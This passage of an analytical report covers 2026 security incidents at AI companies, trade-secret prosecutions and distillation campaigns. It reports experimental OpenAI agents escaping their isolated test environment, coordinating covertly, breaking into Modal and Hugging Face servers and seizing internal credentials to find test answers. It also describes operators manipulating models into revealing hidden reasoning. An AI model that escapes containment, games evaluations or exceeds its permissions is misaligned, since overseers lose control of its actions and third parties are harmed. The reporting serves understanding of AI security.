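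David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access, which made a leak almost inevitable. Nevo's arithmetic about trusting employees supports this. If each of 2,000 people independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of sharing access, the chance that at least one does is about 86%. Lindner also said that if a random online forum could get in, China already had. A capable intelligence service could probably have found a similar route, but the incident does not show that one did, so his claim about China is a guess.

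### Accidental exposure at Anthropic

The public had first learned about Mythos through another mistake. Before Anthropic announced the model, Fortune found details of it in a database the company had left open to anyone on the internet.

At the end of March 2026, a week after the LiteLLM attack, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming assistant. A public release included a file that let anyone reconstruct the program's roughly half a million lines of original code. Anthropic attributed this to human error in preparing the release. The OECD's *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026) notes that no hack was involved but that the code could help future attackers.

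Claude Code runs on a customer's computer and sends requests to a model elsewhere, so its code contains no weights. But competitors could learn from it how Anthropic gets a model to use tools and work through long tasks, and could see unreleased features. Programmers quickly made copies, which Anthropic could not realistically recall. The exposure probably harmed Anthropic less than a leak of training code would have, because anyone can watch Claude Code at work and customers already receive a version that is harder to read. Still, competitors no longer had to work out the details themselves.

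Most of the defences described so far do not prevent this kind of mistake. An isolated network does not help when the company itself publishes the file. Someone has to check the files in each release before it goes out, which is easy to forget when a product is updated often.

### OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced that a large group of AI agents had broken into part of its systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said the company did not yet know which model powered them. Five days later, OpenAI said the models were its own.

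OpenAI had been testing how well several models, including an experimental one it never intended to release, could attack software. Staff had turned off some of the usual safeguards to see the most the models could do, and had tried to isolate the test environment from the internet. OpenAI (2026) explained in its first disclosure that the models found a flaw in a system that supplied software to that environment and used it to get online. They then searched for the answers to the test.

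On the way, the models took over a testing environment that a customer of Modal, a cloud platform, had left open to anyone on the internet. Modal's technology chief said the platform itself was not compromised, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The models used this environment as a base for attacking Hugging Face, which they had inferred might host the answers. They got into Hugging Face using exposed credentials and previously unknown software flaws.

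No one at OpenAI had told the agents to carry out the break-in. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents that were supposed to work separately found ways to leave messages for one another and began dividing up the work. A few refused to take part. Most already had the answers but wrongly believed that the test would also check how they had found them. The break-in did not improve their scores.

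The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which cites OpenAI's technical report. They also copied some private test data into a public dataset. Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had tampered with the models it hosts for the public. Inside OpenAI, the agents gained administrator access to a group of research computers and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials. Neither company's announcements mention stolen model weights.

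One AI company's systems had taken private code and data from another, though nobody at either company intended it. RAND's attack classes assume that somebody wants the information, but a routine test caused this breach. Such incidents may not be unusual, since Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have both said their models hacked real systems during testing before release.

An agent first got onto the internet without permission on 26 May, and a team at OpenAI noticed some of this activity within days. But the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant it was. A security alert led OpenAI to the agents on 19 July, almost eight weeks after the first unauthorised connection. OpenAI later calculated that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning, which had not been running on these tests, would have alerted its security team more than a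 day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

Hugging Face caught the intrusion within days, with help from AI that sorts its security alerts. When its staff tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions with commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they resembled hacking. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and finished in hours. Running it on their own computers also meant they did not have to send the stolen credentials in those records to another AI company.

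### Two breaches at Fireworks AI

Fireworks AI runs models for other companies, including open-weight models and versions customers have adapted. It has more than 10,000 customers, including the coding company Cursor and the software maker Notion. On 6 October 2026, it discovered that somebody was using its internal credentials without permission to get into customers' accounts. It began notifying customers the next day and said it had not detected any unauthorised access to their models or datasets, according to 林's *警惕AI資安風險* (2026).

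Fireworks revised that statement on 9 November, 34 days after it discovered the breach. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reports that the company's investigation had found that the intruders reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts. 林 describes the incomplete models as partial model weights.

Of the 2026 cases, this is the closest to a confirmed theft of weights. How useful partial weights are depends on the model. A frontier model with a third of its layers missing would not work, and the thief could not replace them. But if the customer had adapted an open-weight model, the thief could fill the gaps from the public original and lose only part of the adaptation. Developers also often store an adaptation as a small separate file, so a thief might need only a few hundred megabytes to get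 everything the customer had added. It is not publicly known whose models these were, or whether the intruders copied them or only had access to them.

The second breach began on 23 October, when intruders attacked a cloud company that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. They reached those machines the next day and ran their own program, as Greig (2026) reported in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the breach involved tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data.

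Notion's customers may also have been affected. Notion had used Fireworks to run open-weight models inside its product and to classify how customers were using AI. It learned of the incident on 2 November and disconnected its systems, but four days later Fireworks told it that the intruders might have reached its customers' data. Many of those customers had probably never heard of Fireworks or the cloud company that hosted its machines.

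Investigators attributed the first breach to a well-known criminal group seeking money. Fireworks connected its breaches to a wider series of "LLMjacking" attacks, in which criminals steal credentials for AI services and resell the access while the victim pays the bill. Google's investigators saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day at some organisations. For criminals like these, a working login is worth more than a copy of a model's weights, because they can sell it at once and don't need chips to run the model.

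### Has anyone stolen a leading model's weights?

Bengio and colleagues found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. That was still true in early December 2026 for the leading closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and comparable developers. The LLaMA and Miqu leaks are not exceptions, because people who had received the weights legitimately leaked them, and neither model was a leading closed one.

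| Case | Most sensitive thing exposed | How the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's LLaMA, 2023 | Complete weights | Someone posted a download link |
| OpenAI's forum, 2023 | Research methods | A newspaper revealed it more than a year later |
| Mistral's Miqu, 2024 | Complete weights of an older model | An anonymous user uploaded it |
| Mercor, 2026 | Personal data and source code, possibly customers' research methods | A gang advertised the data and Mercor confirmed a breach |
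| Claude Code, 2026 | Source code | Outsiders found it in a public release |
| Mythos, 2026 | Use of a restricted model, by Bloomberg's account | An unnamed source told a journalist |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | Private code, credentials and test data | Hugging Face announced it |
| Fireworks AI, 2026 | Customer data and partial customer weights | Fireworks notified customers |

Weight theft looks rarer in the table than other kinds of breach, and it probably is. Weights are harder to copy unnoticed than messages or invoices, and most of these intruders had little use for them. A gang that wants a ransom can do more with 40,000 identity documents than with a model it cannot afford to run. The cases are therefore weak evidence of how well the weights would have been protected from someone who wanted them. None of the eight is known to involve a serious attempt by a state to copy a frontier model.

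Several of these breaches became public because somebody published the stolen material or tried to sell it. Others did because they involved customers' data, which usually obliges a company to notify people. A spy agency's theft of a frontier model might involve neither publication nor customers' data, so it could stay secret. The OpenAI forum breach is the best comparison, since the hacker took research information but no customer data, and the public heard about it only because someone told a newspaper.

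The lack of confirmed thefts is strong evidence that no leading model has been leaked publicly, but weak evidence that none has been stolen secretly. If someone had posted a leading model's weights online, as happened with LLaMA, developers would probably have noticed within days, so it is very unlikely that such a model is circulating freely. Suppose someone initially believed there was a 30% chance that a state had already stolen a leading model, and a 20% chance that the public would know by now if it had. Finding no confirmed case should lower the 30% only to about 26%. If the public would have a 90% chance of knowing, the 30% would fall to about 4%. The starting figure is invented, but the comparison shows how much the conclusion depends on how likely the public would be to learn of a theft.

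A victim's own denial can also be premature, as Fireworks' first notice was. A developer that says its weights are safe in the first week of an investigation may be right, but its statement often covers only what it has had time to check.

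## Court cases over employees who took secrets

Companies handle many suspected thefts by employees privately, but some reach court. Witnesses at trial testify under oath and face cross-examination, so a trial record is usually more reliable than a company's announcement about a breach. A complaint or an indictment is much weaker evidence because it contains only one side's allegations.

### What a trade secret claim must prove

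Under American law, information is a trade secret if it is valuable because other people do not know it and cannot easily find it out, and its owner takes reasonable measures to protect it. An unpublished training method or a record of failed experiments can qualify.

The owner of a trade secret can sue anyone who acquires, discloses or uses it wrongfully, such as by theft or by breaking a promise of confidentiality. Working out the secret by studying a product is legal, and so is having the same idea independently. A patent gives stronger protection because it applies even to independent inventors, but its owner has to publish the invention.

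Federal prosecutors can also bring criminal charges, which require more proof.

| Type of case | What the accuser must prove, besides the secret itself | Standard of proof | Possible outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil claim | Somebody wrongfully acquired, disclosed or used the secret | More likely than not | Damages, and orders to return files or stop using them |
| Theft of trade secrets | The thief meant to benefit someone other than the owner economically, and meant to harm the owner or knew the theft would | Beyond reasonable doubt | Up to 10 years in prison per count |
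| Economic espionage | The thief meant to benefit a foreign government or a body it controls, or knew the theft would | Beyond reasonable doubt | Up to 15 years in prison per count |

A person can commit economic espionage without working for a foreign government. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled in 2025 that the foreign government need not have sponsored the theft or received the secret, according to Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets*. The benefit to that government could be strategic or reputational rather than financial, but helping a Chinese company, or the Chinese economy in general, is not enough.

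### Knowledge that people carry with them

Engineers who change jobs are allowed to take their general skills with them but not confidential documents, and it is often hard to tell general skill from a trade secret. Suppose a researcher spends a year discovering that a promising training method fails on large models. At her next company, a colleague proposes the same method in a meeting, she advises against it, and the company drops the idea. Her former employer might argue that she used its trade secret, since in principle the law also protects secrets that an employee has only memorised. But this would be hard to prove, because she copied nothing and only the people in the meeting know why the company dropped the idea.

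Outside California, an employer can often delay this problem with a non-compete agreement, in which an employee promises not to join a rival for a set period. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters, has refused to enforce nearly all such agreements since 1872. The main exceptions are for people who sell a business or leave a partnership. Since 2024, California law has also barred employers from trying to enforce non-competes signed in other states.

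California courts also refuse to bar people from a job on the theory that they would inevitably use a former employer's secrets in it. Federal law lets a judge restrict someone's new job only on evidence of threatened misuse, not merely because of what that person knows.

In Britain, by contrast, Google DeepMind has reportedly held some of its staff to non-competes of up to a year. At the almost threefold yearly improvement that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, much of what a researcher knew about efficient training would be out of date before the new job began.

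Companies in California lack this protection, but they can also hire freely from one another. In summer 2025, Meta recruited at least seven researchers from OpenAI. The law professor Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that such moves had helped Silicon Valley overtake the technology industry around Boston by spreading useful knowledge between firms. A company that complains about losing ideas this way has usually gained some by hiring from its rivals.

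### Linwei Ding and Google's supercomputers

The most detailed public account of an employee taking secrets from an AI developer comes from the trial of Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. His job, helping large numbers of AI chips work together, gave him access to internal documents about Google's data centres.

Ding's lawyers admitted that he copied internal material but described it as notes for his own use. The Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) describes how he copied material into the Notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal Google account. According to The Wire China, a Google security employee testified that this removed details, such as a document's author and original folder, that the company's monitoring software used to recognise confidential files.

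Prosecutors said Ding uploaded 1,255 documents, about 14,000 pages, between May 2022 and April 2023. They identified 105 of them as trade secrets. These covered the design of Google's AI chips, the hardware that connects the chips, and the software that assigns work to thousands of chips at once. The charges did not concern any model's weights. Ding would still have needed to build or buy the chips, but prosecutors argued that with the documents he could have skipped large parts of a design process that took Google more than ten years.

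The uploads began the same month Ding had a video call with Yuan Ye, chairman of a Beijing startup called Rongshu. In June 2022 Yuan offered him the job of chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan a month, then about $14,800. Ding had already uploaded nearly 600 documents when Yuan later asked him about an internal Google library and whether it was confidential. Ding replied that the documents were confidential but that "knowledge is not" once a person has left the job, which is roughly the distinction the law makes.

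Ding left Rongshu in April 2023 and founded his own company, Zhisuan, while still working for Google. That November he presented it to investors in Beijing at an event held by MiraclePlus, a Chinese startup investor. One slide proposed to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform. He also approached state-owned companies and applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai. Prosecutors alleged that he had obtained his place with MiraclePlus partly by giving himself a reference from an email account he had set up in a Google vice president's name.

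In early December, Google's security staff noticed that Ding had uploaded 66 files to a second personal account, and an investigator questioned him by video. Ding said he had no other job and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential files. The investigator closed the case without finding the earlier uploads.

Ding was in China during the call, where it was one in the morning. An intern had been swiping Ding's badge at Google's California office at his request. Google had a system that was supposed to raise an alert when an employee's badge and computer appeared in different places, but the company did not flag the mismatch.

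Around 29 December, someone outside Google told the company about Ding's presentation in Beijing. Staff then searched his records and found the main set of uploads, 19 months after he made the first of them. Ding had resigned three days before the tip and had downloaded the files to his own computer that month. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

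Google's monitoring software recorded about six million uploads and downloads a day. During the period when Ding was taking documents, he averaged fewer than four a day, or less than one in a million of those events. A filter that wrongly flagged one event in 10,000 would have produced 600 false alarms a day. Google had the evidence in its logs, but nobody had a reason to look at Ding until the tip arrived.

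### The verdict and what remains of it

Ding's lawyers argued at trial that the documents were not trade secrets because Google had not protected them properly. More than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of them, some had no confidentiality notice, and Google had published some of the information in patents, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). The defence also said Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents.

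On 29 January 2026, the jury found Ding guilty of seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. The theft verdicts mean that the jury considered Google's precautions reasonable, which is a much lower standard than being able to stop a thief. A company can meet it with access limits, staff training and confidentiality agreements, and still be far from RAND's third security level, which is meant to withstand insiders.

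In June, Chhabria upheld the theft convictions, citing "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial*, 2026). But on 20 August, Chhabria threw out all seven espionage convictions for lack of evidence that Ding had intended or known that he would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026).

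Timing was part of the problem, because most of the evidence about Chinese state bodies came from the autumn of 2023, months after the main uploads. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* quotes Chhabria telling prosecutors they had never linked these later plans to the earlier theft. Prosecutors could have argued that Ding committed a new theft when he downloaded the files that December, but Chhabria did not think they had made that argument to the jury.

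On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026), although Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives the fine as $25,000. The restitution is close to a year's basic salary in the job Rongshu offered him. By October, Ding was appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

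The trial is strong evidence that an ordinary engineer could copy valuable designs from one of the world's most experienced technology companies, but weak evidence that China gained much from them. Prosecutors did not show that Ding sent the documents to anyone, and his lawyers told the court before sentencing that he had never used them to build a product. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge describing the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", though it went unnoticed for 19 months.

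### xAI against a former engineer and OpenAI

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes the chatbot Grok. In August 2025 it sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer who had accepted a job at OpenAI. xAI alleged that Li had copied confidential material about Grok the month before, and that he had admitted taking it. Judge Rita Lin issued a temporary order that kept him away from generative AI work at OpenAI.

Beck Reed Riden, a law firm that has followed the litigation, says the order confirmed that xAI's claim against Li was likely to succeed. The court reached that provisional view before either side had presented its full case, and it did not find that Li stole anything. Reports of the later rulings about OpenAI do not mention a final judgment against him.

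xAI sued OpenAI itself in September 2025. It pointed to eight employees who had left for OpenAI at around the same time, and alleged that Li and another engineer, Jimmy Fraiture, had taken source code and other confidential material. One former employee had allegedly sent source code to a personal device with AirDrop, Apple's tool for sharing files between nearby devices, shortly after accepting a job at OpenAI. xAI claimed that OpenAI had encouraged the thefts and benefited from them.

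OpenAI replied that the employees had left voluntarily and that xAI had not alleged that OpenAI acquired, used or knew about its secrets. Judge Lin largely agreed, reasoning that even if a new employee still had xAI's code, that did not show the employee had used it at OpenAI. Law360's *Judge Skeptical Of XAI's Claims In OpenAI Trade Secrets Suit* quotes her as saying that xAI's theory came within "a hair's breadth" of holding a company liable for mere possession. She dismissed the case in February 2026 but allowed xAI to try again.

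The new complaint focused on a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI alleged that OpenAI wanted to learn about Grok 4 because OpenAI was behind in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and in other methods for refining a model after its main training. OpenAI has said that Li never worked there and that it never acquired xAI's secrets.

On 15 June, Lin dismissed this version too and did not allow xAI to amend it again. She considered questions about a candidate's past projects a routine part of hiring, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). If such questions were enough for a lawsuit, almost any employer who interviewed someone from a competitor could face one. xAI appealed in July (MLex, *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026).

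Lin ruled that xAI's allegations were not enough to support a case against OpenAI. She did not decide whether any of xAI's ideas had reached OpenAI, and no trial has examined the question. It would be hard to answer anyway. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* discusses the difficulty of proving that a rival used a stolen secret in a model. Copied code might turn up in the rival's files, but a training trick may leave no trace, and the rival could have discovered it independently.

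The best evidence would be in the rival's internal messages, code and experiment records. A company can normally demand these only after a judge accepts that its complaint describes a plausible case, so it can lose because it lacks evidence that only its opponent has. But if the rule were relaxed, a company could search a competitor's most sensitive files on little more than suspicion.

The companies that supply training data have had similar disputes. In September 2025, Scale AI sued its competitor Mercor and Eugene Ling, who had moved from Scale to Mercor. Scale alleged that Ling had taken more than 100 confidential documents and had tried to win one of Scale's largest customers for Mercor before he left. Mercor acknowledged that Ling had old Scale files in a personal Google Drive, but said it had never accessed them and had offered to have him destroy them.

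### The thefts that never reach court

The people accused in these cases had ordinary work accounts, as did the contractor in the reported Mythos incident. The tools in the court cases were a notes app, AirDrop and personal cloud storage, and none of the cases involved sophisticated hacking. Banning such tools from computers that hold sensitive research would make this kind of copying harder, but it would not stop someone from photographing a screen.

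Courts also act after the information has moved. xAI sued Li quickly, within weeks of the alleged copying. A judge can order someone to delete files or stay away from certain work, but no order can make an engineer forget a training method, and deleting the original file achieves little if a colleague at the new company has already learned the method.

The people who appear in court are probably not typical of those who take secrets. Ding was caught after he gave a presentation to investors that advertised his connection with Google. If he hadn't given it, he might have flown to Beijing nine days later with the files and faced no criminal case. An engineer who copied the same documents and quietly joined an established company would have been much harder to discover.

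A company that suspects an employee may prefer not to sue. A trial can reveal poor security, and the company has to describe its secrets to the judge and the other side, usually under confidentiality rules. It can dismiss the employee instead, as OpenAI did in October 2026 with three researchers it accused of mishandling sensitive information, an accusation they dispute. The number of lawsuits is therefore a poor measure of the number of thefts.

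A lawsuit doesn't prove a theft either. Companies can also sue to discourage their own staff from leaving or to burden a competitor. When xAI asked for a six-month pause to look for more evidence, OpenAI called it an attempt to "bully" former employees, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026). Lin refused and said xAI should have investigated sufficiently before it sued. She did not find that xAI had sued in bad faith, but Musk and OpenAI have fought each other in court for years, and both have reasons to sue that have little to do with source code.

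### Do lawsuits and prosecutions deter theft?

An established American company has good reason to avoid stolen secrets. In 2017 Waymo, Google's sister company, sued Uber over Anthony Levandowski, a former Waymo engineer. He had downloaded about 14,000 files before leaving, and Uber then bought his startup. Uber settled a year later for shares worth about $245 million. Levandowski pleaded guilty to one count of theft and was sentenced to 18 months, but President Trump pardoned him before he began serving the sentence. A company that remembers this case will tell new employees not to bring any files, though it can still hire them for what they know.

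Foreign states have much less to fear from the courts. *What Every Multinational Should Know About … The First Use of Economic Sanctions*, by the law firm Foley, says that lawsuits and prosecutions are often inadequate when the people who benefit are overseas. American prosecutors spent 15 years pursuing Pangang, a Chinese state-owned company, over the chemical company DuPont's technology for making a white pigment. They permanently dropped the charges in July 2026, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*. Walter Liew, the California engineer who sold Pangang the technology, was sentenced to 15 years in prison in 2014.

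The American government has started to use sanctions where courts cannot reach. In October 2026, it sanctioned MiraclePlus, three investment entities connected with it, and Ding's company. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that Americans may no longer invest in them or buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds. No court has found that MiraclePlus took part in the theft, and prosecutors had accused Ding of deceiving it. The penalty could hurt a firm that wants American investment, but not an intelligence service, which doesn't need it.

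Prosecutions can still make it harder for a state to steal secrets by frightening the people it tries to recruit. An engineer who lives in California can go to prison or lose the right to stay in the country, regardless of who asked for the files. That threat is weaker for someone who already plans to leave the country, and Ding came within a day of leaving.

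## Copying a model through its answers

A rival can learn a lot from an AI company by using the company's model and training another model on its answers, without hacking the company or hiring its engineers. This is called distillation. Researchers call the stronger model the teacher and the weaker one the student.

As Toner told senators, Google researchers developed the original form of distillation in 2015 for image and speech recognition. Developers now routinely distil their own models. Google, for example, makes its cheaper Gemini Flash models by distilling larger Gemini models. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) finds that developers used the technique throughout the later stages of training this year's frontier models. The dispute is over companies that distil a competitor's model against the competitor's wishes.

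### How distillation works

Suppose a company wants its model to get better at repairing faulty database software. It might proceed like this:

1. It collects prompts, such as 200,000 faulty programs with a note on what each should do.
2. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers, along with the teacher's reasoning if it can get it.
3. It runs each repaired program and throws away the ones that still fail.
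4. It trains the student to reproduce the answers that remain.

DeepSeek did this openly with its own model, R1, in January 2025. TheSequence's *The Trace Is the Teacher* (2026) describes how the company had R1 write about 800,000 worked solutions, filtered them for correctness and readability, and used them to train six smaller open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families. The smaller models needed only ordinary training on the text, without reinforcement learning.

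Training changes the student's weights to reduce a number called the loss, which is high when the student predicts the teacher's output badly. At each position *t* in an answer, the teacher gives every token *v* in the vocabulary a probability *p*<sub>*t*</sub>(*v*), and the student gives it *q*<sub>*t*</sub>(*v*). A developer who can see all the teacher's probabilities can use

Loss = −Σ<sub>*t*</sub> Σ<sub>*v*</sub> *p*<sub>*t*</sub>(*v*) log *q*<sub>*t*</sub>(*v*)

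A developer who can see only the text uses

Loss = −Σ<sub>*t*</sub> log *q*<sub>*t*</sub>(*y*<sub>*t*</sub>)

where *y*<sub>*t*</sub> is the token that the teacher actually wrote.

Suppose the text so far is "The soup needs more", and the teacher gives "salt" a probability of 70%, "pepper" 20% and "time" 10%. The student gives them 50%, 30% and 20%. With natural logarithms, the first loss is 0.887. It would fall to its minimum, 0.802, if the student matched the teacher exactly. The second loss depends on which word the teacher writes. It is 0.693 for "salt", 1.204 for "pepper" and 1.609 for "time". Weighted by how often the teacher writes each word, these also average 0.887. Over enough answers, the student therefore learns the same thing from plain text as from the full probabilities, but it needs more answers because each one reveals a single choice instead of the whole list.

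Customers can usually get a model's text but not its full probabilities. OpenAI and Google restricted access to the probabilities after researchers used them to recover a model's final layer. The restrictions made that kind of copying harder but did not prevent copying from the text.

Besides writing answers, a teacher model can invent training problems, remove errors from data or grade another model's work, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from CNAS, a Washington research organisation. The grades serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. Checking a sum is easy, but judging whether a large program has been correctly translated into another programming language may require a very strong model.

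### What the student learns

The student picks up behaviour and skill in the areas the prompts cover. It does not receive the teacher's weights, training code or original data. Distillation requires access to the teacher's answers, so a model used only inside a company cannot be copied this way until an outsider can query it or obtain its output.

A company also needs a reasonably good model of its own to train on the answers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body, describes distillation as a cheap way to transfer skills between models, but notes that the result depends partly on how many answers the developer can collect and how much computing power it has for training. Toner judges that distillation lets a developer speed up or skip some stages of the work but cannot "steal" a model wholesale.

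A copied model may not keep the original's safeguards. If a developer collects a teacher model's answers about software flaws and discards every refusal, the student model learns the skill without learning when to refuse.

Distillation is not illegal in itself, but the leading American companies restrict it in their terms, and breaking those terms is a breach of contract. OpenAI generally forbids customers to use its output to develop competing models, and Anthropic requires permission. Some of the ways companies get access may also be crimes. CNAS suggests that using fraudulent credentials could count as wire fraud or unauthorised computer access. Trade secret law is a less certain remedy because it allows people to study a product, but Toner says that recreating a competitor's training data through distillation might count as acquiring a secret by improper means.

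### What Anthropic found in its logs

In February 2026, Anthropic published the first detailed account of this kind of copying, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. The company accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each a prompt and its answer. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the accounts also broke its geographic restrictions.

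MiniMax's campaign involved over 13 million exchanges, Moonshot's over 3.4 million and DeepSeek's over 150,000. DeepSeek's accounts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers and to grade work against a checklist. They also asked for inoffensive replies to questions about subjects that China censors, probably to train DeepSeek's models to avoid those subjects.

Anthropic said it had identified the companies with high confidence from internet addresses, payment patterns and other details of the requests. It traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched details of Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The MiniMax case is the most persuasive, because Anthropic caught that campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training and could compare the timing with the company's published plans. MiniMax also moved nearly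 half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. Anthropic did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check the attributions.

CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. It says that even split among three companies, this would be far more than the 6.4 billion tokens that DeepSeek is thought to have used in one stage of training R1. That holds for MiniMax and Moonshot, but DeepSeek, the most famous of the three, had less than 1% of the exchanges. If these were of average length, DeepSeek collected about 1.4 billion to 3.6 billion tokens, less than it is thought to have used in that one stage.

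Later counts were much higher. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic accused Alibaba of running 28.8 million interactions through 25,000 fraudulent accounts in six weeks. In September, Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, though the two counts may overlap. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* reports a peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. That averages about 860 a day per account, or one every 100 seconds around the clock.

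Anthropic's September report described a total of nearly 200 million exchanges in five campaigns, according to Сизов's *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek* (2026). ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) adds that the companies had bought transcripts from resellers and secretly passed their own customers' requests to Claude. Passing on these requests would give a developer realistic prompts as well as strong answers, while the customer thought a Chinese model was replying.

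### Attempts to recover hidden reasoning

A model's reasoning is often more useful for training than its final answer. The answer to a hard math problem might be a single number, while the reasoning could run to thousands of tokens and show the student model which approaches to try. Lambert argues in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that data without the reasoning would be very hard to train on. Many providers therefore hide a model's full reasoning and show customers a summary.

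On 30 September 2026, OpenAI reported in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* that the campaign's operators had manipulated its models into reproducing reasoning that customers were not supposed to see. It said the operators had not broken its encryption or reached its stored conversations.

*OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI traced the campaign back to 1 July. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users, an average of four each. By 28 July, when it shut the campaign down, it had counted 15,000 users. This pattern is almost the opposite of the one in the Alibaba case, and a limit on each customer's usage would hardly have affected the campaign.

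OpenAI said people working on behalf of Moonshot were behind a "core cluster" of the activity, but it didn't know whether all of it was connected. Johnson pointed out that OpenAI offered no technical evidence for naming Moonshot. OpenAI told him it was withholding further details for security reasons. That may be justified, since explaining how it traced the accounts would help the next group avoid being traced. But it leaves outsiders with less information than Anthropic gave them in February.

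Researchers have found related weaknesses. In August, eight researchers described a way to recover hidden reasoning with the help of a weaker model that lacked newer protections. The Stack's *Stolen valor* reports that their paper suggested Moonshot might have used this method and also implicated Z.ai's GLM-5.2, the model Hugging Face had used to investigate its break-in. In October, Xint said it had found a flaw in OpenAI's compaction process, which condenses a long conversation so that a model can keep working on it. Townsend's *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (2026) reports that the flaw let researchers move records of reasoning from one model to another, which could make distillation cheaper. Xint's finding does not show that any rival used the flaw.

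Hidden reasoning is hard to protect because the model may need it again. If a customer asks a follow-up question, the service has to keep the earlier reasoning or give the customer an encrypted copy to send back. Either way, if the model can read that reasoning, a prompt might get the model to repeat it.

### The American government's accusations

In April 2026, a White House memo accused organisations based mainly in China of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The Chinese embassy called the accusation "pure slander", as quoted in PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*.

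On 8 September, three American security agencies went further and named six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) says that the companies had taken billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies allegedly saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among developers. If one route to the models stopped working, their software switched to another.

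The agencies can draw on intelligence that no company has, so their accusation adds weight to the companies' reports. But parts of the advisory are inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, both after the period the agencies gave. DeepSeek had released the original R1 and V3 by January 2025, but the dates conflict even if the agencies meant later versions. The list for Moonshot also includes gpt-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's open-weight models.

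The agencies also say that Moonshot extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Lambert thinks Fable 5 appeared too late to have affected K3. Several providers independently reported that the companies used American models, so these mistakes and disputes don't undermine that general finding. They are a reason to be cautious about the advisory's statements on which teacher improved which student.

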